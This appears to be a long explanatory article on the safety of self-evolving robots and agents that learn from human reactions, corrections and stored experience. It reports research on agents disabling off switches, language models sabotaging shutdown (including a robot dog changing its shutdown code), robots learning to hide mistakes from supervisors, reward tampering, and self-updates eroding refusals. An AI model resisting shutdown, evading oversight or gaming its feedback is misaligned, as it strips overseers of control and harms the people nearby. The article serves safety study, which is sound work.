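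Neither remedy works when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the gentle pour takes longer, so more steam drifts into the owner's face and she squints. If the decoder then flags 30 per cent of good gentle pours, it will flag 33 per cent of all gentle pours, but still only 21 per cent of hasty ones. The robot will come to prefer the hasty pour, and more data will only make that wrong preference look more certain.

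### What a reaction leaves open

Even a perfect decoder would only detect that someone had reacted. The robot would still have to work out what the reaction was about.

For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed 49 people who used it. The robot did not learn from them. It made 43 errors, some of them planned, such as brewing without a cup in place, and all but one drew a visible reaction.

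The most common reactions gave little information about the robot. People smiled after 60 per cent of errors, but they also smiled in 62 per cent of interactions outside the errors. They smiled at friends, passers-by and their phones. Grimaces were much more informative because people grimaced only after errors, but they followed only 21 per cent of errors. Stepping in to help the robot was the clearest signal and the closest to a deliberate correction. People did this after 44 per cent of errors and never otherwise.

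It can be hard to tell which movement someone is reacting to. People took almost 19 seconds on average to react to the coffee robot's errors, though the delays varied widely. By then the robot may have moved on to another step. Brain blood flow lags by five to seven seconds. Error-related potentials come faster, but Ehrlich and Cheng note that they can be decoded reliably only when actions are well separated in time. The robot in their game revealed its answer at a single moment, whereas a robot carrying a full cup across a kitchen moves continuously.

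People may also notice a mistake without showing it. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports on 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes and made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting. Participants pressed a button after each exchange to record whether they had noticed a mistake. A face-reading model did no better than chance at predicting these answers, even though the same method could recognise obvious confusion. People who watched silent clips of the participants got only 56 per cent right.

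This need not contradict the coffee study, because the two measured different things. Stiber and colleagues knew when each error had happened and looked for a reaction to it. A robot that learns from faces has to infer the error from the reaction, as the people watching the silent clips did. A dropped coffee capsule is also harder to ignore than a tactless remark.

It is also unclear whose interests a reaction reflects. Cui and colleagues' participants wanted the taxi to do well because their pay depended on its score, but people at home have no such arrangement with their robot. If the robot rushes past a visiting toddler to deliver the tea hot, its owner may smile while the toddler flinches. If the robot's camera is pointed only at the owner, the robot will count the delivery as a success. When a robot learns from brain signals, only the person wearing the sensor can influence it, and only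 if the decoder works for that person. Ehrlich and Cheng's decoder did not work for three of the 16 people they tested.

The decoder's output may not match even the wearer's opinion. In the blood-flow studies, the labels came from comparing the robot's actions with those of near-optimal policies, not from asking participants for their opinions. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that these labels may not reflect a person's true judgement. Someone who prefers a robot to move slowly and carefully could therefore end up training it to move fast.

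A reaction also doesn't show whether it concerns safety or taste. The coffee robot sometimes took two cups instead of one so that the drink would not be too hot to hold, but some participants thought this was an error. A robot that learned from their reactions might have stopped using the second cup and burned people's fingers.

### Feedback without oversight or consent

A person whose wince changes a robot's policy still has none of the four powers of an overseer. She may not even know that the robot is learning, let alone which of its movements her wince affected or how its behaviour will change.

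People who know they are giving feedback can also overestimate what it achieved. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked participants to correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, then offered them an updated version. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though they had been warned that updates could make the agent worse. They judged updates more accurately after watching the old and new versions side by side in a situation where their performance differed most. These participants had deliberately corrected individual moves, and an owner who had only winced would have even less idea of what to check.

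Agreeing to be filmed does not mean agreeing to let a robot learn from your reactions. Cui and colleagues told participants that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes" and explained the rest afterwards. Explaining everything beforehand could have affected the results, because someone who knows that a robot is learning from her face may start making faces at it deliberately, and her feedback is then no longer implicit. Delaying the explanation is reasonable in a short experiment with a debriefing, but hard to justify when a robot works in someone's kitchen.

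It may not be necessary to hide a robot's learning from people. Before the robot began adapting, Ehrlich and Cheng told participants that its behaviour might change in response to their brain activity, and the robot still learned.

The coffee study shows that getting consent takes a lot of work, even just for recording. Stiber and colleagues taped a line on the floor, put up signs, asked users to agree on a touch screen, and discarded the video from the camera that detected people approaching. A dinner guest would not normally get this kind of notice. If a robot learns from the guest's expression, it may retain what it learned after the guest has left and the recording has been deleted. Storing the recording also raises privacy problems.

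### Better reactions without better behaviour

A robot rewarded based on people's reactions can increase its reward either by serving them better or by changing how they react.

The simplest way for a robot to reduce the frowns it detects without improving its work is to avoid being seen. Suppose the owner frowns at 5 per cent of careful pours and 15 per cent of hasty ones. If the robot pours hastily while her back is turned, and the camera records only one frown in five, the decoder detects frowns after 3 per cent of those pours. Hasty pouring behind her back therefore scores better than careful pouring in front of her. The robot can learn to do this without intending to deceive, by trying both and repeating what scored well.

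A robot could also change what its owner expects. Error-related potentials seem to respond to violated expectations, so if the robot leaves a puddle on the counter every day, its owner may stop being surprised and the error signal may fade, even though the counter is just as wet. Something similar happened with the coffee robot. Three of the seven people who came back had seen it fail before and reacted when it worked, one of them saying, "oh it worked this time". A decoder that treated any strong reaction as a complaint would have penalised the robot for succeeding.

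The people in Ehrlich and Cheng's game also changed. Some robots began glancing back and forth between the chosen object and the person, a kind of nodding that nobody had programmed or expected, and people apparently learned to read it. This was harmless because the person and the robot shared the goal of a correct guess. But a robot's reward can also rise merely because a person gets used to behaviour that does not serve her.

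*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats the problem mathematically. Standard methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If an AI system can alter them, training may reward it for doing so in ways people would not want. One partial remedy is to shorten the period over which the system adds up its rewards. A robot scored only on the next ten seconds gains nothing from gradually lowering its owner's standards over a month, though it still gains from pouring when she isn't looking. The paper compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences can change. Each either permits some unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

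*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, which used language models. The researchers deliberately trained a model so that, for certain prompts, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. Another model, standing in for human judges, ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. After training on those rankings, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19 per cent to 100 per cent, even though the judge usually ranked the answer without the word higher when two answers were otherwise similar. A ranking records only which answer is better, not why, so training reinforced the quality and the word together. The researchers also amplified brand promotion and statements favouring self-preservation by repeatedly picking the highest-scoring answer.

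Hahm and colleagues showed that ordinary feedback can amplify an existing link between quality and bias, though they built in the link themselves and did not show that models create such links on their own. A smile is even less specific than a ranking. If the tea robot happens to praise a brand of biscuits whenever it serves a good cup, its owner's smile will reinforce both the tea-making and the praise.

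None of the robot experiments described here tested whether a robot would learn to manipulate people's reactions. Their sessions were short, and most of the robots had few ways to influence people. A household robot that talks, chooses when to work and sees the same people every day would have many more.

### Asking, confirming and limiting

Janssens and colleagues suggest that robots should deliberately elicit feedback where they need it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm names the thing it is unsure about, such as how to move around a laptop, before asking a person to demonstrate. The person then knows that the robot is learning and what it is trying to learn. But answering questions takes effort, which learning from unintended reactions was meant to avoid.

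A compromise is to let a reaction trigger a question instead of an update. With the decoder in the worked example, the tea robot would ask about 131 of every 1,000 pours. At five cups a day, that is about two questions every three days. Roughly two thirds of them would be false alarms, but each would take a few seconds of the owner's time instead of teaching the robot something wrong. If the robot checked every small movement, it would raise false alarms all day and be too disruptive to use. This approach also misses errors that nobody visibly reacts to.

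Developers can also limit how much implicit signals count. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated arm with the reward

r = r_task + α(0.5 − p),

where α sets the weight of the brain signal. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of tests without the signal, in 37 per cent with α at 0.3, and in only 14 per cent with α at 0.5. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact figures mean little. The earlier study by two of the same researchers got its best results from the heaviest weight it tried, 0.7, though with a different reward formula. Developers probably can't choose a safe weight once and use it for every task.

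Which behaviours the signals are allowed to change may matter more. A manufacturer could let smiles and frowns adjust how much the robot talks, or how fast it pours within a tested range. Changes to the water temperature, the grip on a full kettle or the distance from a child would need an explicit decision by someone who knows the reason for the current setting. Changing the coffee robot's second cup would also need such a decision, even though the cup looked like a mistake to some users.

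## Does learning from corrections make an agent easier or harder to correct?

Stopping a robot or taking over its controls sends a clearer signal than frowning at it, but the robot can still learn the wrong thing. Suppose the owner of the tea robot presses the stop button whenever it carries the kettle over her laptop. If the robot trains on these stops, it may learn to go round the laptop. As with frowns, it may instead learn to take the short route only when she is out of the room, or to approach from the side where she can't reach the button. Training that rewards the robot only for being stopped less often would reinforce any of these habits.

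Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of such an agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
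- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

The last requirement matters most for a self-evolving robot, which has to remain correctable after every update.

An agent does not need a survival instinct to resist correction. If it chooses whatever best serves its current goal, it will usually serve that goal worse once someone switches it off or gives it a different one. Soares and colleagues examined a possible fix, which compensates the agent for being shut down. Let U_N be the agent's normal goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down. Once someone presses the button, the agent pursues U_S + f, where

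f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

and E stands for the expected value. The compensation f makes a press worth exactly as much to the agent as no press, so it gains nothing by paying to prevent one.

But the agent would also give up nothing to keep its shutdown routine working. A tea robot with this goal would prefer an update that saved one second per cup but deleted the routine that halts its arm, because the term f makes up for whatever the robot loses after the button is pressed. None of the designs in the paper meets all five of its requirements for a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by a paraphrase of those requirements.

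### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) approaches the problem through the agent's learning rule instead of its goal. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The designers want the robot to prefer the outdoor job, but the shutdowns may teach it to stay indoors.

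Whether this happens depends on how the robot estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. Two standard rules move the estimate towards different targets after each step:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in the next situation s′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), using the action that the robot actually takes next

Here r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. In this example, γ is 0.9 and the robot does one job at a time. Going outside earns no immediate reward. Once the robot is there, carrying a box is worth 1 and a shutdown is worth 0. Q-learning gives the trip a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because carrying the box remains the best available action even when a person prevents it. Sarsa gives it a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the next action was a shutdown half the time. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes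 outside and the Sarsa robot stays in to sort.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property. Sarsa has it after a small change that makes the update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one a person forced on it. In both cases, the designers must treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. If they record it as an event in the world, such as a gust of wind, Q-learning will also learn to take interruptions into account.

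The proof makes assumptions that a kitchen robot would not meet:

- There are finitely many situations, and the robot can get from any one to any other. A broken cup already violates this.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while gradually settling on the actions it rates highest.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.
- The designers have chosen the correct reward for the task.

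The theorem also allows the robot to sometimes ignore the stop button so that it can do this exploration. The probability that it obeys rises towards 1 as training continues, but few owners would accept a stop button that is unreliable at first.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. The Q-learning robot does not resist being carried in from the rain, but it learns nothing from it, so it keeps going out and someone has to keep carrying it in. Designers want this if the reward is correct and the rain is incidental. But people often stop a robot because its reward leaves something out, such as damage to a freezer door, and then they do want it to learn from being stopped.

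Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other learning rules and tested four of them in small simulated worlds. In one world, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward overall.

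In a second world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. Agents trained with the two learning rules that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those trained with the two rules that had disabled the switch avoided it. A rule that ignores a person's override can also ignore damage that stops the agent from moving as intended. This is a problem for robots because their joints wear out. Designers can sometimes train an agent not to resist overrides and still to account for damage, but only by deciding in advance which disturbances the learning rule should count.

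A third world resembles testing an update before release. A supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the agent's real task if the simulated copy exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept aborting its task. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious.

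Even an agent that accepts every interruption may be less safe just after one. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose policy keeps a running memory of the flight. When another controller temporarily took over, the memory filled with the results of movements the policy had not chosen, and the risk of collision rose after the policy regained control. The best of their redesigned memories reduced these collisions by 74 per cent.

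### The off-switch game

A robot could also have a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

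Suppose the tea robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the owner always judges correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working because her decision gives it information it lacks.

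Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2 only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, deferring is better only while e < 1 − p, that is, while the owner makes mistakes less often than the robot expects to.

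At p = 0.99, the limit on her error rate falls to 0.01. Acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so the robot gains only 0.1 by deferring. If the tea goes cold during the wait and loses 0.2 of its value, the robot should not defer even to a perfect judge.

A robot that learns from experience could reach this level of confidence quickly. If it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, its estimated chance of success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 0.99 after 98 good cups. If the owner wrongly stops 2 per cent of good actions and misses 2 per cent of bad ones, the robot's calculation now favours ignoring her. Out of 10,000 actions, it expects her to stop 198 of the 9,900 good ones and 98 of the 100 bad ones, so it estimates that about two thirds of her stops are mistakes.

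The calculation is correct if the 0.99 is correct, but the robot may have poured all 98 cups in an empty kitchen, and now there is a child in the room. If the true probability is 0.9, acting at once is worth 8 and deferring is worth 8.8, but the robot calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.7 for deferring. An update that raises the robot's confidence more than its reliability therefore makes it harder to correct, even if its goal has not changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly caution designers that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

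They also show that a robot with no uncertainty should defer only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which a person with limited rationality first communicates a preference and the robot estimates from it what she wants. In this version, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty, though uncertainty alone does not guarantee this. A self-evolving robot should therefore record with each update how uncertain its estimates are and in which conditions they hold. It should become less confident again when it enters a new room or its gripper wears down.

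Even in the model, an agent should not always defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. But a car that overestimates its own driving would also withhold the switch from an adult.

### How robots use corrections in practice

Developers of current robots store human interventions and train the policy on them, so the off-switch game does not describe these robots. RECAP, for example, treats every expert correction as a movement to copy.

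Another approach penalises whatever the robot did just before someone stepped in. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan give such actions a reward of −1 and the agent's other actions 0. They describe an earlier method, RLIF, that also assigns −1 to the step before an intervention. The penalty is useful when interventions reliably indicate bad behaviour, because the agent learns to avoid the situations that lead to intervention. But it also gives the agent an incentive to avoid interruption, which safe interruptibility was meant to remove. If the agent could hide a mistake from its supervisor, it would avoid the penalty just as if it had not made the mistake.

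Xue and colleagues partly address this by training a second system to decide when to call for help. People then have time to look at the situation and judge whether each call was justified. The researchers tested this on simulated walking robots and cars, where the learning agent had no obvious way to disable the system watching it.

In September 2026, a team mostly from AgiBot published a method that turns corrections into a constraint. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, keep RL Token's arrangement, in which a small network refines the movements that a frozen VLA proposes. They add a correction model, a network that learns from interventions how a person would change each proposal and how consistently people make that change. Training then maximises the task reward while trying to satisfy

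(1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ ε.

Here aᵢ is one component of the robot's chosen movement, such as the angle of one joint at one moment, hᵢ is the predicted human version, and σᵢ is how much people's corrections to that component vary. D is the number of components, and ε sets how much deviation the constraint allows. In the phone-charging task, corrections to the most variable joint varied about three times as much as those to the most consistent one, so the same departure from the human version counted about one-ninth as much on the variable joint. The robot therefore has to follow people closely where they agree, but has more room to look for a better movement where they don't.

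On real two-armed robots, the method raised the success rate from 90 to 100 per cent for plugging in a phone charger, from 0 to 85 per cent for hanging up a snack packet, and from about 37 to 90 per cent for aligning a cloth. Each figure comes from 60 trials, and the charger and cloth trials covered only the final, most delicate part of the task. The robots started with about 20 episodes of corrections and had 70 more episodes of practice.

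BEE also avoids one of the problems with Sarsa. When it estimates the value of a movement, it assumes that the robot's own policy will choose the next one, even if a person took over. In Langlois and Everitt's analysis, this kind of rule gives an agent no reason to avoid interruptions, although their proofs cover agents that store values in tables, not neural networks. The corrections influence the policy separately, through the constraint. In principle, a robot trained this way can learn from corrections without learning to avoid them.

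However, the constraint is not a safety limit. It applies during training, and the policy still breaks it in a substantial share of training situations. Zhao and colleagues expect this because new corrections keep adding unfamiliar cases. The constraint also measures how consistent people are, which may differ from how much they care. If operators steer around a child sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, their corrections will vary widely, and the constraint could become loosest where a collision would matter most. The predictions are also less reliable where people have given few corrections, such as in rare emergencies.

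### What a falling intervention rate shows

Zhao and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of control steps during training in which a person is in charge. For BEE it was 12 per cent on the charger task, 17 per cent on the snack task and 65 per cent on the cloth task, all lower than for their version of RL Token. A lower rate is ambiguous for an overseer, although developers treat it as progress because it means less work for people.

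Suppose a robot has 100 dangerous moments in 1,000 tasks, and its supervisor notices and stops 90 of them. Later she steps in only 45 times. At least three changes could explain this.

| What changed | Dangerous moments | Interventions | Dangerous moments nobody stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting point) | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The robot behaves better | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Half the problems now happen out of sight | 100 | 45 | 55 |
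| The supervisor notices only 45 per cent | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The intervention rate looks the same whether the number of dangerous moments that nobody stopped halves or rises more than fivefold. Supervisors can miss problems if, for example, the robot starts working in a room with no camera or gripping objects in a way that weakens them but doesn't break them at once. Supervisors can also become less attentive. Xue and colleagues note that people tire as training goes on and may fail to recognise danger, and that network delays can affect remote control. A fall in the rate might also mean only that overcautious supervisors have stopped intervening needlessly.

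A low intervention rate can be misleading. In the charger task, a method that just imitated operators' corrections had a rate of 7.8 per cent, lower than BEE's 12.2 per cent, but its robot succeeded in only 63 per cent of trials, worse than before it had learned anything. Zhao and colleagues caution that these rates are not directly comparable between methods, which is another reason not to rank robots by them.

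An overseer needs a second measurement that does not depend on the supervisor's reactions. Zhao and colleagues tested their robots with interventions switched off and counted successes, so people could not have been quietly rescuing the robots. For dangerous behaviour, someone could review a random sample of recordings, including many in which nobody stepped in. A company could also stage harmless faults to measure how many its supervisors notice. Without such checks, a robot that trains on interventions may be learning from a signal that weakens as people come to trust the robot.

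### Do the models apply to real robots?

An agent can learn to disable its off switch without understanding what the switch does, as long as disabling it is physically possible, happens at least once by accident and leads to more reward. Soares and colleagues write that corrigibility problems emerge only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code, but the simulated agents that disabled their switches were extremely simple. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent in a small grid world learned by trial and error to leave its rewarding square, disable the stop button and go back.

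It is sensible to put a robot's stop button out of its reach and wire it to the motors, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that does not learn to keep people from using the switch. A robot that cannot touch its button may still learn to work where nobody is close enough to press it.

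The off-switch game is limited to a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. A self-evolving robot faces the same owner every day and changes its estimates of what she wants after each press of the switch, but *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves this repeated version to future work.

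Soares and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty is enough. They imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure how to do it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them, because it is uncertain about how to reach its goal but not about whether the goal is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoids this problem because it treats a press of its off switch as evidence that its estimate of what the person wants is wrong. That only works if its designers have correctly modelled how presses relate to what people want, and the paper leaves errors in that model to later research.

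A robot's controller can interfere with a stop button. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. When the model saw a person press a button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The experiment did not train the model on being stopped, so it does not show that interventions teach a controller to resist them.

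There is much more evidence from software agents. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Several of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain this behaviour better than self-preservation, according to a replication project published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation. The models' sensitivity to wording partly supports that explanation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the robot dog's resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation. Under either explanation, a stop button is unreliable if it works only when the instructions are worded well.

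None of the studies of learning robots described so far reports that corrections taught a robot to avoid being corrected. But none of them set out to look for this, and most of the robots had little opportunity to do it because they worked at fixed stations while an operator watched. In BEE's charger task, for example, learning could change only how the seven joints of one arm moved. A developer could test for avoidance by comparing a robot's behaviour before and after an update, with the supervisor sometimes present and sometimes apparently absent. If the robot became more careful only when someone was watching, a drop in how often the supervisor intervened would be a warning sign.

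## How do self-made updates make an agent less safe?

An agent can become less safe even when nobody corrects or attacks it, through changes that make it better at its job. The tea robot might find that checking for hands near the spout never made any difference over a hundred good cups, and stop checking.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's own updates take it in a direction nobody intended, with undesirable or harmful results. All the agents they tested were software that wrote code, operated computers or answered customers, and none controlled a robot.

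### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues describe four parts of an agent that can change: its language model, memory, tools and workflow. Developers usually design updates to these parts to raise the agent's total performance over many tasks. Caution adds to that total only when a task rewards it, so an update can remove the agent's caution without penalty.

The team tested each part separately.

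| Part | How the agent changed it | Effect on safety | Effect of a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrained on tasks it had generated itself | Safety scores fell in every model trained this way | Extra safety training raised one model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it started |
| Memory | Saved strategies from earlier coding tasks | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent | An instruction to treat memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9 per cent |
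| Tools it made | Built a tool for one task and reused it in another | On average, 65.5 per cent of the later tasks were done unsafely | The team proposed automatic checks but did not test them |
| Tools it found | Adopted public code with malicious parts hidden in it | The most careful of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the code | An instruction to check for safety first raised this to 69.0 per cent |
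| Workflow | Reorganised its own steps over 20 rounds | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent | A safety reminder raised refusals to 13.1 per cent |

Researchers tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of retraining and found that their safety scores fell gradually. Safety also declined when the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

Memory could do the same damage suddenly, with no change to the model's weights. In a customer service simulation, an agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The exact size of the drop is unreliable because, with only ten queries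 per test, each one moves the result by ten percentage points.

The researchers also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models repeated whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories they never did so. In one case, earlier patients had liked being reassured, so a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The team designed the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 60 per cent figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises in ordinary use.

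The changes to tools and workflows could make an agent less safe even when they looked harmless. The reorganised coding workflow produced three answers and picked the best, but the fullest answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. In another case, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. A robot could make the same kind of mistake by picking up a glass with a grip it had learned on tins.

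### Harm carried over in a saved skill

One unsafe request can affect people long after the person who made it has gone. Suppose a visitor persuades a tea-making robot to skip its check for hands, and the robot saves the shortened routine as a skill called "quick cup". A month later, its owner asks for a quick cup. She is at risk only if the saved skill omits the check and the robot selects that skill and follows it.

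Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, built a test that records these three stages separately. They too studied software agents doing ordinary computer work. Each run began with 18 learning tasks, alternating between three harmful requests and three harmless ones. The agent updated its skill library after every three tasks. The test software then wiped everything except the library and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. Agents without a library almost never caused harm on these tasks, so any harm in the new session probably came from the saved skills.

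All 21 tested combinations of agents and learning methods saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there. In the paper's opening example, an agent saves a project set-up routine that also sends private settings to an outside address. It later runs the routine for someone who asked only for the standard set-up.

This experiment measured contamination by harmful requests. When the researchers replaced those requests with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. In two combinations examined more closely, the rate rose from 16 to 35 per cent after just the first three harmful tasks, and reached 41 per cent after nine. All the agents ran on the same language model, so the figures might differ for other models.

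Learning improved the agents' work on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also made them carry out more of the harmful requests in 17 of them. A developer who chose a learning method by task success alone would not notice that the agents had become less safe.

Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which reviews a skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. It can delete or narrow an unsafe step but cannot add anything. With two learning methods on one agent, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. The agent also completed fewer of the harmless tasks there, 40.7 per cent instead of 53.3, because some skills mixed a useful procedure with an unsafe step. A second version keeps a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. With this version, the agent completed 52.0 per cent of the harmless tasks,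 and harm was slightly higher than with the first version, at 5.3 per cent.

### Evidence from simulated homes

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from BEE's, describes a similar test in a simulated household. Seven language models planned a simulated robot's actions and stored lessons from 269 harmless tasks, while their weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the models 269 hazardous instructions, involving dangers such as fire, electric shock and breakage.

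All seven models became more likely to carry out hazardous instructions. On average, the share they carried out rose from about 22 to 30 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest rise, from 24.5 to 36.4 per cent.

Longer prompts can also change how a language model behaves, so the researchers replaced the stored lessons with extra instructions of the same length. Compliance stayed close to its original level, so the content of the lessons caused most of the rise. The lessons described how to get things done. One advised the agent to focus on the main goal and avoid unnecessary distractions, which could help it find a lamp but would not help it decide whether to pour water over the lamp.

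Some of the agents' earlier responses had been safe only because the agents failed to plan correctly. Annotators examined cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18 to 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, they found that the lesson had mainly helped the agent lay out its plan correctly. Knowing the cause matters for finding a remedy, but the danger to people near the robot is the same whatever the cause.

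In a version of the experiment with web tasks, storing examples of refusals limited the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. Both versions tested which instructions an agent accepts, so they provide little evidence about whether updates make a robot's movements more dangerous.

### Memory that makes an agent safer

Self-updating can also improve safety. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of simulated household tasks, in which the instructions are harmless but hazards come up along the way. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a dusty plate should wipe the plate first.

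Their agent had fixed rules about what counted as a hazard, and it learned how and when to deal with each hazard. After every task, software checked a record of the task against the rules and stored examples of success and failure. The agent used these examples to rewrite its own guidance. The researchers paused the learning every 20 tasks and tested the agent on the same 90 new tasks.

| Stage | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
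|---|---|---|
| No safety memory | 63.3% | 17.8% |
| Starting memory, one example per hazard | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| After learning from 60 tasks | 64.4% | 42.2% |

At first the memory made the agent clumsy. It turned off a tap as soon as it noticed the water running, before the cup was full. With practice it learned to wait. The share of tasks it completed unsafely fell from about 46 to 22 per cent, a large improvement, but 22 per cent is still far too high for a real kitchen.

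Memory probably helped here and did harm in the other household study because the agents stored different lessons. Zhao and colleagues tested agents that kept lessons about finishing tasks, whereas Sima and colleagues built one that kept lessons about hazards and could not change the rules used to judge whether it had handled a hazard well. In a separate test, storing experience added little by itself. An agent that kept only records of past cases completed 21.3 per cent of tasks safely, compared with 18.4 per cent without memory and 48.7 per cent for the full system.

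The two studies also tested different dangers, and an agent that learns to wipe plates may still obey an instruction to start a fire. If the fixed rules omit a hazard, or the agent's vision model fails to detect it, the software will record an unsafe task as a success and the agent will learn from it.

### Losing a skill that is rarely needed

There is very little direct evidence from physical robots, and none of the studies discussed here reports one that became dangerous through updates it had started itself. Few robots make such updates, and researchers have hardly begun to look for the problem. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI*, warn that self-evolving agents may erode their own safety training, but they base this on the software results of Shao and colleagues.

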